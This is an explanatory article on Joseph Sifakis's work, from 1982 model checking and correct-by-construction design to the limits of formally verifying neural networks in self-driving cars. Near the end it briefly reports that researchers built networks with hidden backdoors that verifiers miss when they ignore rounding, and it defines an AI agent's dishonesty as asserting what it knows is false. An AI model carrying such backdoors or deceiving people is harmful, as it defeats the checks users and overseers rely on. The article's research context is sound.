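# Joseph Sifakis: from model checking to the limits of verifying AI systems

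## Proof on a model: Queille and Sifakis, 1982

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, shared the 2007 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for model checking. This is an automatic way to prove that a model of a system meets its specification. He now argues that systems built on neural networks cannot yet have the guarantees that aircraft, trains or self-driving cars require. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) asks for failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation for safety-critical tasks, a level he calls "currently impossible to achieve with AI components".

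Such demands apply to critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do grave damage. Engineers can test whether a flight controller is safe by running it on chosen inputs and watching what happens. They can also try to prove it safe by describing it mathematically and showing that no behaviour the description allows breaks the requirements. A failed test reveals a defect, but passed tests, however many, don't show what happens on untried inputs. Sifakis bases much of his case about AI on this limit of testing. He holds that engineers can prove traditional systems safe because they can model them as transition systems, but can only test neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

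### States, steps and temporal logic

A transition system is a set of states together with the possible steps between them. A railway level crossing, for example, has six states if the train can be far away, near or on the crossing, and the barrier can be up or down. One possible step is a near train rolling onto the crossing. A run is any path through the states that follows the steps, and it may go on forever. A specification is a precise statement of the properties that the runs must have, for instance that the train is never on the crossing while the barrier is up.

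Early work on model checking dealt with concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side and exchange signals. Errors in these programs depend on the exact order in which the processes act. Edmund Clarke, who shared the Turing Award with Sifakis and Allen Emerson, recalls in Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008) that testing is poor at finding such errors because they are hard to reproduce. Researchers in the 1970s therefore wrote proofs by hand. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recount in their Turing lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), that these proofs worked for small programs, but that even a short program could need a long proof.

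In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed specifying such programs in temporal logic, a formalism for describing change over time. The table shows three of its operators, which are enough to follow what came next. The letter p stands for any fact that is true or false in a state.

| Operator | Symbol | True in a state when |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | AG p | p holds in every state of every run from there |
| Eventually p | AF p | every run from there reaches a state where p holds |
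| Possibly p | EF p | at least one run from there reaches a state where p holds |

Logicians call this a branching-time logic because several futures can branch off from one state and the operators distinguish what happens in all of them from what happens in some. The operators can be combined, so AG EF start means that a restart remains possible from every state the system can reach. "Always not bad" is the same as "not possibly bad", so computing the states from which something bad is possible also shows whether the system is safe.

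### The CESAR tool and its example

Jean-Pierre Queille and Sifakis combined these pieces in *Specification and Verification of Concurrent Systems in CESAR*, which they presented in Turin in April 1982. Grumberg and Veith reprint the paper at the end of their volume. CESAR was an interactive tool for designers of distributed applications. In his list of *Software Tools*, Sifakis dates it to 1980–82, describes it as the first model checker, and names Queille as its developer.

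The user first wrote the application in a language modelled on CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), Tony Hoare's 1978 notation for processes that exchange messages. CESAR then automatically translated the program into an interpreted Petri net. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move the tokens between places. The positions of the tokens show how far each process has got. An interpreted net also attaches conditions and assignments involving the program's variables to the transitions. Token positions and variable values together make up a state, and each firing of a transition is a step, so the net defines a transition system. The user wrote the specification separately, as a set of formulas in a branching-time logic. CESAR computed the states in which each formula was true, and the verdict depended on whether these included the initial states.

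Queille and Sifakis illustrated all this with the alternating bit protocol, a 1969 method for getting messages across an unreliable link. The sender attaches a bit to each message and keeps resending the message until it receives an acknowledgement with the same bit. It then flips the bit and goes on to the next message. Verimag's *An alternating bit protocol* describes a version in which the receiver remembers the bit of the last message it accepted. If the next message to arrive has the same bit, the receiver treats it as a repeat and only acknowledges it again. Otherwise, it accepts the message as new.

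Suppose the sender transmits a payment order with bit 1, the receiver accepts it, and the link loses the acknowledgement. When no acknowledgement arrives, the sender transmits the order again. Because this copy also carries bit 1, the receiver discards it and repeats the acknowledgement. Without the bit, the receiver could not distinguish the copy from a second, identical payment.

The choice of operator matters even for a protocol this small. The requirement that the receiver never accept the same message twice is an "always" property. The requirement that delivery of the current message stay possible from every state the protocol can reach is a "possibly" property inside an "always", and it rules out a deadlock in which each side waits for the other. The stronger property, that delivery is inevitable, is false on a link that can lose any message, because in one possible run the link loses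 every copy. To exclude that run, engineers add a fairness constraint, an assumption that a link in constant use lets messages through again and again. Clarke points out in his chapter for Grumberg and Veith that Queille and Sifakis did not implement fairness constraints. Sifakis told him that another 1982 paper by Queille and himself could express one class of them.

### Computing a fixed point

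The theory behind CESAR's last step came from Sifakis's earlier work. He wrote it up as a research report in December 1979 and published it in a journal as Sifakis (1982), *A unified approach for studying the properties of transition systems*. He defines a property by a set of target states and one of ten types of reachability, and shows that one can prove such properties by computing fixed points.

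For "possibly p" the idea is short. A state can reach p if p already holds in it, or if one of its steps leads to a state that can reach p. Write P for the set of states where p holds, and pre(Z) for the set of states that have at least one step into a set Z. The set of states that can reach p then satisfies the equation

Z = P ∪ pre(Z).

The right-hand side is a predicate transformer, a function that takes one set of states and returns another. It is monotonic, meaning that adding states to Z never removes states from the result. A set that the function returns unchanged is a fixed point. In a finite system, applying the function repeatedly, starting with the empty set, produces the smallest fixed point. Each round can only add states, so a system with n states reaches it after at most n rounds.

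Here is a system with five states, s0 to s4, that starts in s0. State s4 is bad. The steps are s0→s1, s0→s2, s1→s0, s1→s3, s2→s0, s3→s4 and s4→s4. The computation runs backwards from s4.

| Round | States found so far | Newly found, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s4 | s4 is bad itself |
| 2 | s3, s4 | s3 has a step to s4 |
| 3 | s1, s3, s4 | s1 has a step to s3 |
| 4 | s0, s1, s3, s4 | s0 has a step to s1 |
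| 5 | s0, s1, s2, s3, s4 | s2 has a step to s0 |
| 6 | s0, s1, s2, s3, s4 | nothing, so the computation ends |

The initial state is in the final set, so the system can fail. The table also gives a failing run, s0→s1→s3→s4, which starts at s0, found in round 4, and moves at each step to a state found one round earlier. Engineers can use such a run, called a counterexample, to locate the fault.

Without the step s1→s3, round 1 still gives s4 and round 2 still gives s3 and s4. Round 3 adds nothing, because no step from s0, s1 or s2 now leads to s3 or s4. The computation ends with s0 outside the set, which proves that no run from s0 ever reaches s4. Three rounds of set operations cover infinitely many runs, since the system can go to either s1 or s2 each time it returns to s0. The computation has to find the smallest fixed point, because the set of all five states also satisfies the equation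 but wrongly includes s0, s1 and s2, from which the system can never reach s4.

The two systems would have been hard to tell apart by testing. If the original system takes the step from s1 to s3 only once in a million visits to s1, a thousand test runs that each visit s1 once have a 99.9 percent chance of all passing.

The one change for "eventually" is that a state now joins the set only if all its steps lead into the set. In the original system, this gives just s3 and s4. Failure is possible from s0 but not inevitable, because the system can alternate between s0 and s2 forever.

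### Clarke and Emerson

Clarke and Emerson developed the same method in the United States, in what Clarke calls an "essentially simultaneous discovery of an idea whose time was ripe". By his account in Grumberg and Veith, the idea came to him after a talk on branching-time logic in January 1981. He spent hours drawing small state graphs and checking by hand which formulas held in them. He often guessed wrong, and he looked for an algorithm to do the checking. He and Emerson presented the result in May 1981. Queille and Sifakis issued their technical report that June, and Clarke probably learned of it only in late 1982.

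Queille and Sifakis's method differs little from Clarke and Emerson's. Both evaluate formulas of a branching-time logic by computing fixed points. Queille and Sifakis's operators POT and INEV correspond to "possibly" and "eventually", but their logic had no operator for "p holds until q does", a difference Clarke considers trivial. They also did not analyse their algorithm's running time. Clarke and Emerson found that the running time of theirs grew with the square of the number of states, and Clarke doubts that their first algorithm could have handled a thousand states. Clarke and Emerson also coined the name "model checking", using "model" in the logician's sense of a structure in which a formula is true, rather than a simplified copy.

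In *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1983), Clarke, Emerson and Sistla reduced the time needed for model checking to linear in the size of the state graph. The resulting tool handled between 10,000 and 100,000 states and found previously unknown errors in published circuit designs. It did not print counterexamples, but Clarke's student Michael Browne added them to a successor in 1984. Some engineers now use model checking only for counterexamples.

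The Turing Award citation, printed with the lecture by Emerson and colleagues, recognises the 1981 papers as founding the field. According to the citation, the technique determines algorithmically whether an abstract model satisfies a formal specification, and produces a counterexample if the model does not.

### The model and the machine

A proof of this kind is about the model. Suppose the real machine can take the step s1→s3, but the engineer forgot to include it in the model. The computation ends with s3 and s4, and the proof is valid, but the machine can still fail.

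In his part of the lecture with Emerson and colleagues, Sifakis says a model must be faithful to its system, meaning that engineers can check a relation between the two which ensures that what holds for the model holds for the system. He wants tools to generate models automatically from system descriptions, as CESAR did from its programs. This is fairly easy for computer chips, because their design files translate directly into logical equations, and he thinks this probably explains why model checking succeeded so quickly there. Software is harder, because someone must first define exactly what each construct of a language like C or Java means. Sifakis wrote that nobody knew how to build faithful models of software and hardware together in the same detail, since timing, memory and energy all affect how the two interact. Engineers validated even a single node of a wireless sensor network by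 testing physical prototypes or by improvised simulation.

He has a similar worry about specifications. An algorithm can check that a set of requirements is free of contradiction, but this does not show that the set includes everything important. For example, the five-state system would have passed if nobody had marked s4 as bad. Sifakis sees no agreement even on what completeness would mean.

### State explosion

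The other limit is size. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, because every combination may occur. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion, and an eleventh multiplies that by ten. Data also multiplies the states, since a 32-bit counter alone has more than four billion. This growth is called state explosion. Clarke, in his part of the paper by Emerson and colleagues, calls it the major problem of the field. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

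Researchers have greatly raised the limit for systems with a regular structure. In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realized that a program could store a set of states as one compact logical formula instead of listing them. This let his group verify examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and by the time of the lecture refinements had raised that number to 10¹²⁰. Another approach is to check a simplified model that keeps every step of the original and may add some. If no run of the simplified model goes wrong, no run of the original does either. A counterexample may be spurious, however, because it relies on an added step. The tool then refines the model and checks again.

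A third technique searches only for failing runs up to a fixed length. In one circuit with 9,510 memory elements, it took 69 seconds to find a bug that appears 37 steps into a run. When the search finds nothing, engineers can rule out failures only if they also show that the chosen length is enough. Otherwise a longer run could still fail, just as an untested run could after testing.

In the lecture, Sifakis wrote that the algorithms had become fairly efficient but that all of them meet inherent limits on large systems. He hoped for better ways of simplifying models and, in the longer term, for compositional methods, which infer the properties of a whole system from those of its parts. The main compositional method proves that a component behaves well provided its surroundings meet certain assumptions. It had worked less well than expected, partly because finding the right assumptions can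 take as much work as checking the whole system at once. He thought a general theory of composition would be "highly intractable", and proposed studying particular properties, such as freedom from deadlock, and particular architectures, such as components connected in a ring or a star. Designers could then follow rules that work for these cases from the start, so that a system would have the property because of the way they built it.

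## Correctness by construction: rigorous system design

When Sifakis received the Turing Award, his group at Verimag had been looking for such rules for years. *Rigorous System Design* (Sifakis, 2013) gathered the results into a programme for building systems that combine software and hardware, such as flight controllers or car electronics.

Sifakis criticizes checking partly because it comes too late. In the standard development process, engineers split the requirements for a system into requirements for its components, build each component, then assemble and test the whole. He objects that correct components do not guarantee a correct system. For example, mutual exclusion requires that two components never use a shared resource at the same time. Each component may use the resource correctly on its own, but the two may still use it at once when combined. The number of unforeseen interactions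 can grow exponentially with the number of components. Engineers discover them during assembly, when fixing them means redesigning components they thought were finished.

Sifakis took chip design as one of his models for a better process. Chip designers use a limited number of component types that all work in step, and they rely mainly on standard architectures and automatic synthesis for correctness. Designers of larger systems, however, must combine components that differ in timing, programming style and means of communication.

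### Four principles

Sifakis's programme has four principles. Separation of concerns means designers first write software that performs the right functions, then deal with the time, memory and energy it needs on a real machine. Component-based construction means they assemble systems from reusable parts, with explicit rules for how the parts work together. Semantic coherency means one language defines the meaning of every description of the system, from the first model to the code. Correctness by construction means that designers reuse architectures with proven properties, and that each step towards the code preserves the essential properties already established.

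Sifakis aims for accountability and does not promise flawless systems. He uses "accountability" to mean that designers can state at each step which requirements the system satisfies and which it may not.

The move from software to hardware is especially difficult. Execution times depend on where data is stored in memory, and the longest can be ten times the shortest. Designers of critical systems therefore plan for the longest time. This can still fail because a system that is safe when every action takes its maximum time may become unsafe when one action finishes early. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. It does not occur in deterministic models, where each state and input allow only one next step.

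### Two components and one interaction

The Verimag group put these principles into practice in BIP, a framework named after the three layers of its models: behaviour, interaction and priority. Each component's behaviour is a small transition system. Some of its steps have names, called ports, through which the component can act together with others. A connector joins ports of different components into an interaction, a single step that the components take together. Priorities govern the choice between interactions that are possible at the same time.

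Basu, Bensalem and colleagues (2011), in *Rigorous Component-Based System Design Using the BIP Framework*, a paper that Sifakis co-wrote, illustrate this with two components of a robot. One, called Activity, carries out a long computation. The other, the Service Controller, starts the computation, follows it and handles errors. In a simplified version, the controller is either waiting or supervising, and the activity is either idle or running. Both have a port named "start", and a connector joins the two ports. Neither component can then start alone. If a second connector joins their "finish" ports in the same way, the four combinations of states look like this:

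| | Activity idle | Activity running |
|---|---|---|
| Controller waiting | Initial state | Unreachable |
| Controller supervising | Unreachable | Reached by "start" |

No step leads to the activity running unsupervised, so nobody has to search the finished system for such a run. Priorities work similarly. In the full example, if both "fail" and "finish" are possible, a priority rule allows only "fail", so the robot deals with the error first.

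The BIP tools derive code from a model in stages. They add a description of the hardware, replace the interactions with message protocols, and generate C code. The protocols are necessary because distant processors cannot take a joint step directly. The processors must exchange messages to confirm that all the partners are ready and to settle conflicts when one component could join either of two interactions. According to Basu and colleagues, every model along the way is observationally equivalent to the original, meaning that an observer who sees only the interactions could not tell them apart. Safety properties proved for the original model therefore still hold at the end of the process.

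### The Dala robot

The group tried the method on Dala, an autonomous rover that already had working control software. They rebuilt its functional layer, whose eight modules read the laser sensors, map obstacles, navigate, control the wheels, move two cameras, supply power, heat the robot and emulate radio contact with an orbiter. The BIP version had 268 basic components and 1,141 connectors, and called about 280,000 lines of existing C and C++ code.

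The group used their tool D-Finder to look for deadlocks. The wheel module alone has an estimated state space of more than 10²⁶ states, so D-Finder does not build it. For each component, it computes an invariant, which is a condition that holds in every state the component can reach. It then computes further invariants from the connectors. Every reachable state of the module satisfies all these invariants, so if no deadlocked state satisfies them all, the module cannot deadlock. Checking the wheel module took less than ten minutes, and checking all eight modules took about 22 minutes.

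The tool found two deadlocks, one in the antenna module and one in the navigation module, and the group corrected both. They also proved that the laser, mapping and navigation modules cannot deadlock when combined, and that data passing between the mapping and navigation modules are fresh. They report no such proof for the eight modules together.

Other properties followed from how the software was built. For example, the robot may drive to a destination only after the services for initialisation, setting the parameters and setting the speed have succeeded. In the older software, a separate handwritten program enforced such rules. In BIP, a connector blocks the drive command unless all three services have the right status. When the group then injected faults into the running robot, the software kept it out of unsafe states.

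Dala shows that the method can work on a real robot, but construction did not replace checking. The navigation rule held by design, whereas a checker was needed to verify freedom from deadlock, and it found errors. A deadlock proof also does not show that the C and C++ code computes a correct map of the obstacles.

### Autonomy and criticality

Sifakis then asked what changes when a system has to choose its own goals in surroundings its designers cannot fully predict. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He divides autonomy into five functions, shown here with examples from a self-driving car.

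| Function | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extract relevant information from sensor data | Recognise a cyclist in a camera image |
| Reflection | Build and update a model of the surroundings | Track where nearby vehicles are heading |
| Goal management | Choose goals that suit the situation | Decide to overtake |
| Planning | Work out actions that achieve the goals | Time the lane change |
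| Self-adaptation | Adjust goals and plans through learning and reasoning | Leave larger gaps on an icy road |

A thermostat is automatic but not autonomous by this definition. It switches between two modes at fixed temperatures, and its readings need no interpretation. In a fully autonomous system, machines perform all five functions.

Planning is the function closest to model checking. The planner searches the state graph for a region that contains no bad states, that the environment cannot force the system to leave, and from which the system can reach its target. Machine learning was decisive for perception, the function furthest from model checking. Sifakis considers learning essential for autonomy but thinks it meets only a small part of what autonomous systems need.

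How much assurance a system needs depends on its task. In the 2013 monograph, Sifakis calls a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, mistakes or attacks by users, and disturbances from its physical surroundings. He pairs trustworthiness with criticality, the degree of harm that could result if the system does not behave as expected. Many web services can fail occasionally as long as they recover quickly, so their designers plan for the average case. Designers of flight controllers plan for the worst case and may reserve orders of magnitude more resources than the task needs. He thought that the need for such reserves, together with the limits of the available methods, kept critical systems small. A self-driving car is as critical as a flight controller, but its surroundings are far more varied.

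In *Autonomics* (2019), Harel, Marron and Sifakis give the example of a robot that parks cars. Customers might ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do then. Developers cannot list all such situations in advance. Sifakis and his coauthors call for ways to combine explicit models with machine learning in a system's decisions, which they treat as an open problem. They add that many difficulties, such as specifying what the robot should do, would remain even if researchers solved all the problems of machine learning.

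In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022), Sifakis and David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, proposed such a combination, called hybrid design. They argue that autonomous systems are too complex for purely model-based design and that end-to-end learning cannot make them trustworthy enough. Hybrid design combines the two approaches, trading off trustworthiness against performance. In a car, for example, a neural network can recognise objects while conventional software decides when to brake.

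### Safe driving in free spaces

Sifakis and his Verimag colleague Marius Bozga have a mathematical guarantee for the conventional part of such a car. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) assumes a central coordinator that allots each vehicle a free space, a stretch of road in which it may move, and proves that traffic is safe if the coordinator and the vehicles all keep to their contracts. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) removes the coordinator, so each autopilot works out its own free space from the traffic rules and what it can see.

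The free space begins at the vehicle's position p and ends at a point π. This point is never beyond the vehicle ahead, or beyond the sign or light guarding a junction that the vehicle may not yet enter. Speed limits can bring it closer. If B(v) is the distance needed to stop from speed v, the vehicle must always satisfy

p + B(v) ≤ π.

In other words, it can always stop within its free space.

At a yield sign the autopilot also has to allow for traffic on the main road. It approaches so that it can stop at the sign, and goes ahead only if

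Vₐ · t + B(Vₐ) ≤ dₐ.

Here dₐ is the distance of the approaching car from the junction, Vₐ is the speed limit on the main road, and t is the time the vehicle needs to clear the junction. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, the crossing takes four seconds, and cars brake at 3.4 metres per second squared. The approaching car covers 56 metres in that time and needs another 28 to stop, so it must be at least 84 metres away. If the autopilot can see only 70 metres along the main road, it must assume that a car is coming at the speed limit just beyond that point, so it must wait.

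Bozga and Sifakis prove safety by induction. In a safe state, no two free spaces overlap. During the next short time step, every vehicle stays within its own free space, so none can collide. At the end of the step, every vehicle can again stop within its new free space, so the new state is also safe. Traffic that starts in a safe state therefore stays free of collisions and keeps to the traffic rules. The proof avoids state explosion because it covers any number of vehicles without listing their combined states.

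It depends on these assumptions:

- A separate perception module supplies a correct map of the surroundings, including the shape of the roads, the signs and lights, and the position and motion of obstacles.
- The autopilot has two correct functions for the vehicle's dynamics: its stopping distance from any speed, and the largest speed change it can make in the next time step within the limits ahead.
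- All vehicles obey the traffic rules and stay in their free spaces, and they signal lane changes.
- Stretches of road separate junctions, crossings and merging points, so that a vehicle has at most one of them in view ahead. The roads that join its route have none in view either, apart from entrances to the same junction.
- The visible stretch of road never shrinks back, either ahead or along a joining road, and a vehicle at the entrance to a junction can see all of it.
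- Speed-limit signs stand well apart, and limits never rise on the approach to a junction or other critical stretch.
- The time step is so short that a vehicle covers no more than its stopping distance in one step. If the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h, this means at most 200 milliseconds.

Real roads often violate the last four assumptions, which Bozga and Sifakis call mild. Fog can cut visibility within seconds, many city streets have several junctions in view, and human drivers break the rules. The model contains vehicles and signals but no pedestrians. The theorem rules out collisions but does not guarantee that any vehicle reaches its destination. Two cars that stop at an all-way stop at the same moment would wait for each other forever. The proof excludes this case, and Bozga and Sifakis suggest resolving it with a fixed order of priority. When they published the result, they had not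 yet implemented the autopilot or tested it in simulation.

The assumption about perception matters most, because the autopilot computes everything else from the map. Suppose the approaching car in the example is 40 metres away, but the perception module puts it at 100. That is more than the required 84 metres, so the autopilot pulls out. Unless the other car brakes, it reaches the junction in about three seconds, one second before the way is clear. The proof is still valid, but it applies only if the car is as far away as the map shows.

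Bozga and Sifakis note that perception in existing self-driving systems relies heavily on neural networks. Designers have no chain of property-preserving steps from a specification of "cyclist" to a trained network that recognises one. In September 2026 Sifakis proposed an agent architecture in which modules for perception, reacting to the outside world and managing the agent's own condition share an explicit knowledge base of goals, rules and facts. He suggests that such knowledge might be the only way to compensate for the missing safety guarantees, but calls this "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution".

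## Proof about neural networks: Sifakis's argument and the replies

Designers who have no way to build a perception network correctly might still hope to prove a trained one correct. Sifakis argues that they can't, and Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call model-based verification of self-driving systems "virtually impossible". Put together, the argument runs as follows:

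1. To prove a system safe, engineers need a faithful model of the system and its surroundings, a formal specification, and a check that finishes in reasonable time.
2. Neural networks are opaque, so engineers cannot analyse their inner structure in a meaningful way.
3. The surroundings of a self-driving car are too complex to model.
4. Engineers can therefore only test systems with learned components.
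5. Tests can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none.
6. Such systems therefore cannot reach the level of assurance of traditional critical systems.

Hardly anyone disputes the limit of testing. The argument depends on whether opacity and complex surroundings really rule out proof.

### Technical and non-technical systems

Sifakis calls a system technical if a mathematical relation between its inputs and outputs defines its correct behaviour without ambiguity. Traditional software is technical, and so are chess programs and autopilots, which work with numbers. A system is non-technical if its inputs or outputs are sensory or linguistic, so that someone has to interpret them before judging the result. Language models are his main example. No formal rule leads from the question "What is the capital of France?" to the answer "Paris". People agree on that answer, but they may disagree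 about whether an answer is fair, and Sifakis holds that test results for properties like fairness have no objective value.

A self-driving car can contain both kinds of system. An autopilot that receives a map of positions and speeds is technical, because formulas such as those for stopping distance define what it should do. The perception network that produces the map from camera images is the other kind, because deciding whether a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian requires interpretation. An end-to-end system does both jobs in one network.

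Sifakis also wants some AI systems to have what he calls cognitive properties, which depend on what a system knows as well as on what it does. For example, an agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p),

that is, if x asserts p while knowing that p is false. When a chatbot asserts that the Earth is flat, anyone can observe the first half. The second half requires access to the agent's knowledge, which is one reason why Sifakis wants agents to keep an explicit knowledge base. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of weights, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it "knows" a given fact. The formula is precise, but nobody can yet apply it to such a model.

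### An exactly defined function

Calling a trained network a black box can mislead, because anyone who has its numbers and the recipe for combining them can compute its output for any input. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compares a deep network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write, and points out that this opens new lines of research in program analysis. People find such code hard to understand, but a program can still analyse it. Some researchers have turned small networks into the kind of model that Sifakis used in 1982. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) lists twelve studies that apply model checking to networks, five of which represent the network as a finite-state machine.

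This model still differs from the machine, because most verifiers calculate with real numbers while computers round. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group found inputs for which a running network violates a property that a verifier had proved for its idealised version. Another group built networks with hidden backdoors that verifiers miss if they ignore rounding. These defects are serious, but engineers know the same problem from other numerical software, and some verifiers now allow for rounding.

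A missing model of the network, then, can't be the whole objection. There may be no check that finishes, no specification, or no model of the network's surroundings.

### How a verifier proves a bound

The main reply to Sifakis is a field called neural network verification. Researchers describe a region of inputs P and a set of acceptable outputs Q for a network f. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that

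for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Many of the networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A simple example is a network with two such neurons. Its input x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1 metre. The neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output is an alarm level y = a + b. Engineers want to be sure that y never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can try several ways of proving this for every position at once.

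| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a and b each lie between 0 and 1 | y ≤ 2, which is too weak |
| Case splitting | If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0. If x < 0, then a = 0 and b = −x | y ≤ 1 in both cases |
| Linear bounds | a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2 for every x in the range | y ≤ 1 |

Intervals fail because they include the impossible case where a and b are both 1. Case splitting handles each combination of on and off neurons separately, and each combination is a linear problem that standard algorithms solve easily. But this leads to another form of state explosion, because each extra neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons, there can be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

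Linear bounds avoid splitting into cases by placing a straight line above each neuron's output. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out. The lines are loose in places. At x = 0, they allow an alarm level of 1, although the true level is 0. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer, so the leading verifiers start with bounds and split cases only where the bounds are too weak. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

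Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers have to find out by experiment how well verifiers work in practice.

### Aircraft that avoid each other

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment in proving properties of neural networks. They examined a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe two aircraft, for instance their speeds and the distance between them, and its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. One required property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

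Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, fixes inconsistencies as it runs, and splits cases only when necessary. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, lists this delayed splitting among the optimisations that made the solver practical. The solver could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

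ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the claim that engineers can only test neural networks, not prove properties of them. Its networks are as opaque as any others of their size, because nobody can tell from their weights why they produce each turn. But engineers could write "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges for five numbers. ACAS Xu is a technical system in Sifakis's sense, and that matters more here than its opacity.

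### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The networks vary greatly in size:

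| Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated quadrotor drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying photos into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Estimating distance in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The problems behind the 94 percent success rate are not a random sample of what engineers would like to prove. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and its proposers choose networks and time limits that give the tools a chance of solving the problems. VGG16, the largest network, accounts for only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to a single pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly.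 Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the same network sizes for the previous year.

Deployed models can be far larger. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as VGG16 and about five million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as Llama. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of how hard a network is to verify, since the number of inputs and the size of the region matter too. Still, this gap supports Sifakis's view that a direct proof about a large model is out of reach today.

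### What the proofs cover

A successful proof may still establish less than a passenger would want. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that the network still gives the right label when no pixel in a given photo changes by more than a small amount. Konstantin Kaulen contributed networks with state-of-the-art robustness to the 2026 competition. One sorts small photos into ten classes and gets 83.5 percent right. For 66 percent of the photos, α,β-CROWN proved that the network keeps giving the right label under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. It ran out of time on about 7 percent. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 gets 57 percent right, and the proofs cover 35 percent.

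These figures are very far from the failure rates that Sifakis demands, and the property covers only slightly altered copies of one photo that a person has already labelled. A photo of a pedestrian in the rain, half hidden by an umbrella, is not a slightly altered copy of any photo in the test set. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so researchers usually settle for small regions around known examples. A faster verifier would not change this, because nobody can write "every image that contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels.

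One way around the problem is to put a second network, an image generator, in front of the network under test. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the generator draws what a car's camera would see with another vehicle at a given distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true value. The inputs are now the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, so engineers can again write the specification as ranges. The property rules out the kind of error that made the autopilot pull out in front of a car 40 metres away. However, the proof covers only images the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera might see.

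### Closing the loop

A car's network also affects its own next input, because its output moves the car. In closed-loop verification, researchers therefore examine a network together with a model of what it controls. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables each, and its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must show that a set of states meets the safety constraints and that no step leads out of the set. Bozga and Sifakis used the same inductive reasoning for their free spaces.

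What a proof establishes in the drone benchmark depends on the model of the surroundings. The benchmark's designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, because this makes verification easier. The resulting proof therefore applies only to a drone that moves as the network predicts.

Researchers have also applied these methods to a real underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, described in the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). The vehicle's developers verified both the networks that interpret sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop, and supplemented the proofs with simulation. Ocean currents and poor sensing made the surroundings only partly predictable. The workshop's participants, many of them specialists in formal verification, consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

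City traffic is even harder because it includes people who decide for themselves what to do. Sifakis's point about complex surroundings therefore holds, even for a car with no neural network.

### More hopeful researchers

Wing expects formal verification to contribute more than Sifakis does. Engineers traditionally prove a property P of a model M. Wing proposes adding a description D of the data that the network will meet, and proving P for D and M together. Requiring a proof for all conceivable data would be too demanding, because the network only has to work on real-world data. To justify trusting D, Wing suggests checking it with statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. The proposal identifies the missing assumption about the data but does not provide it, and Wing accepts that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized".

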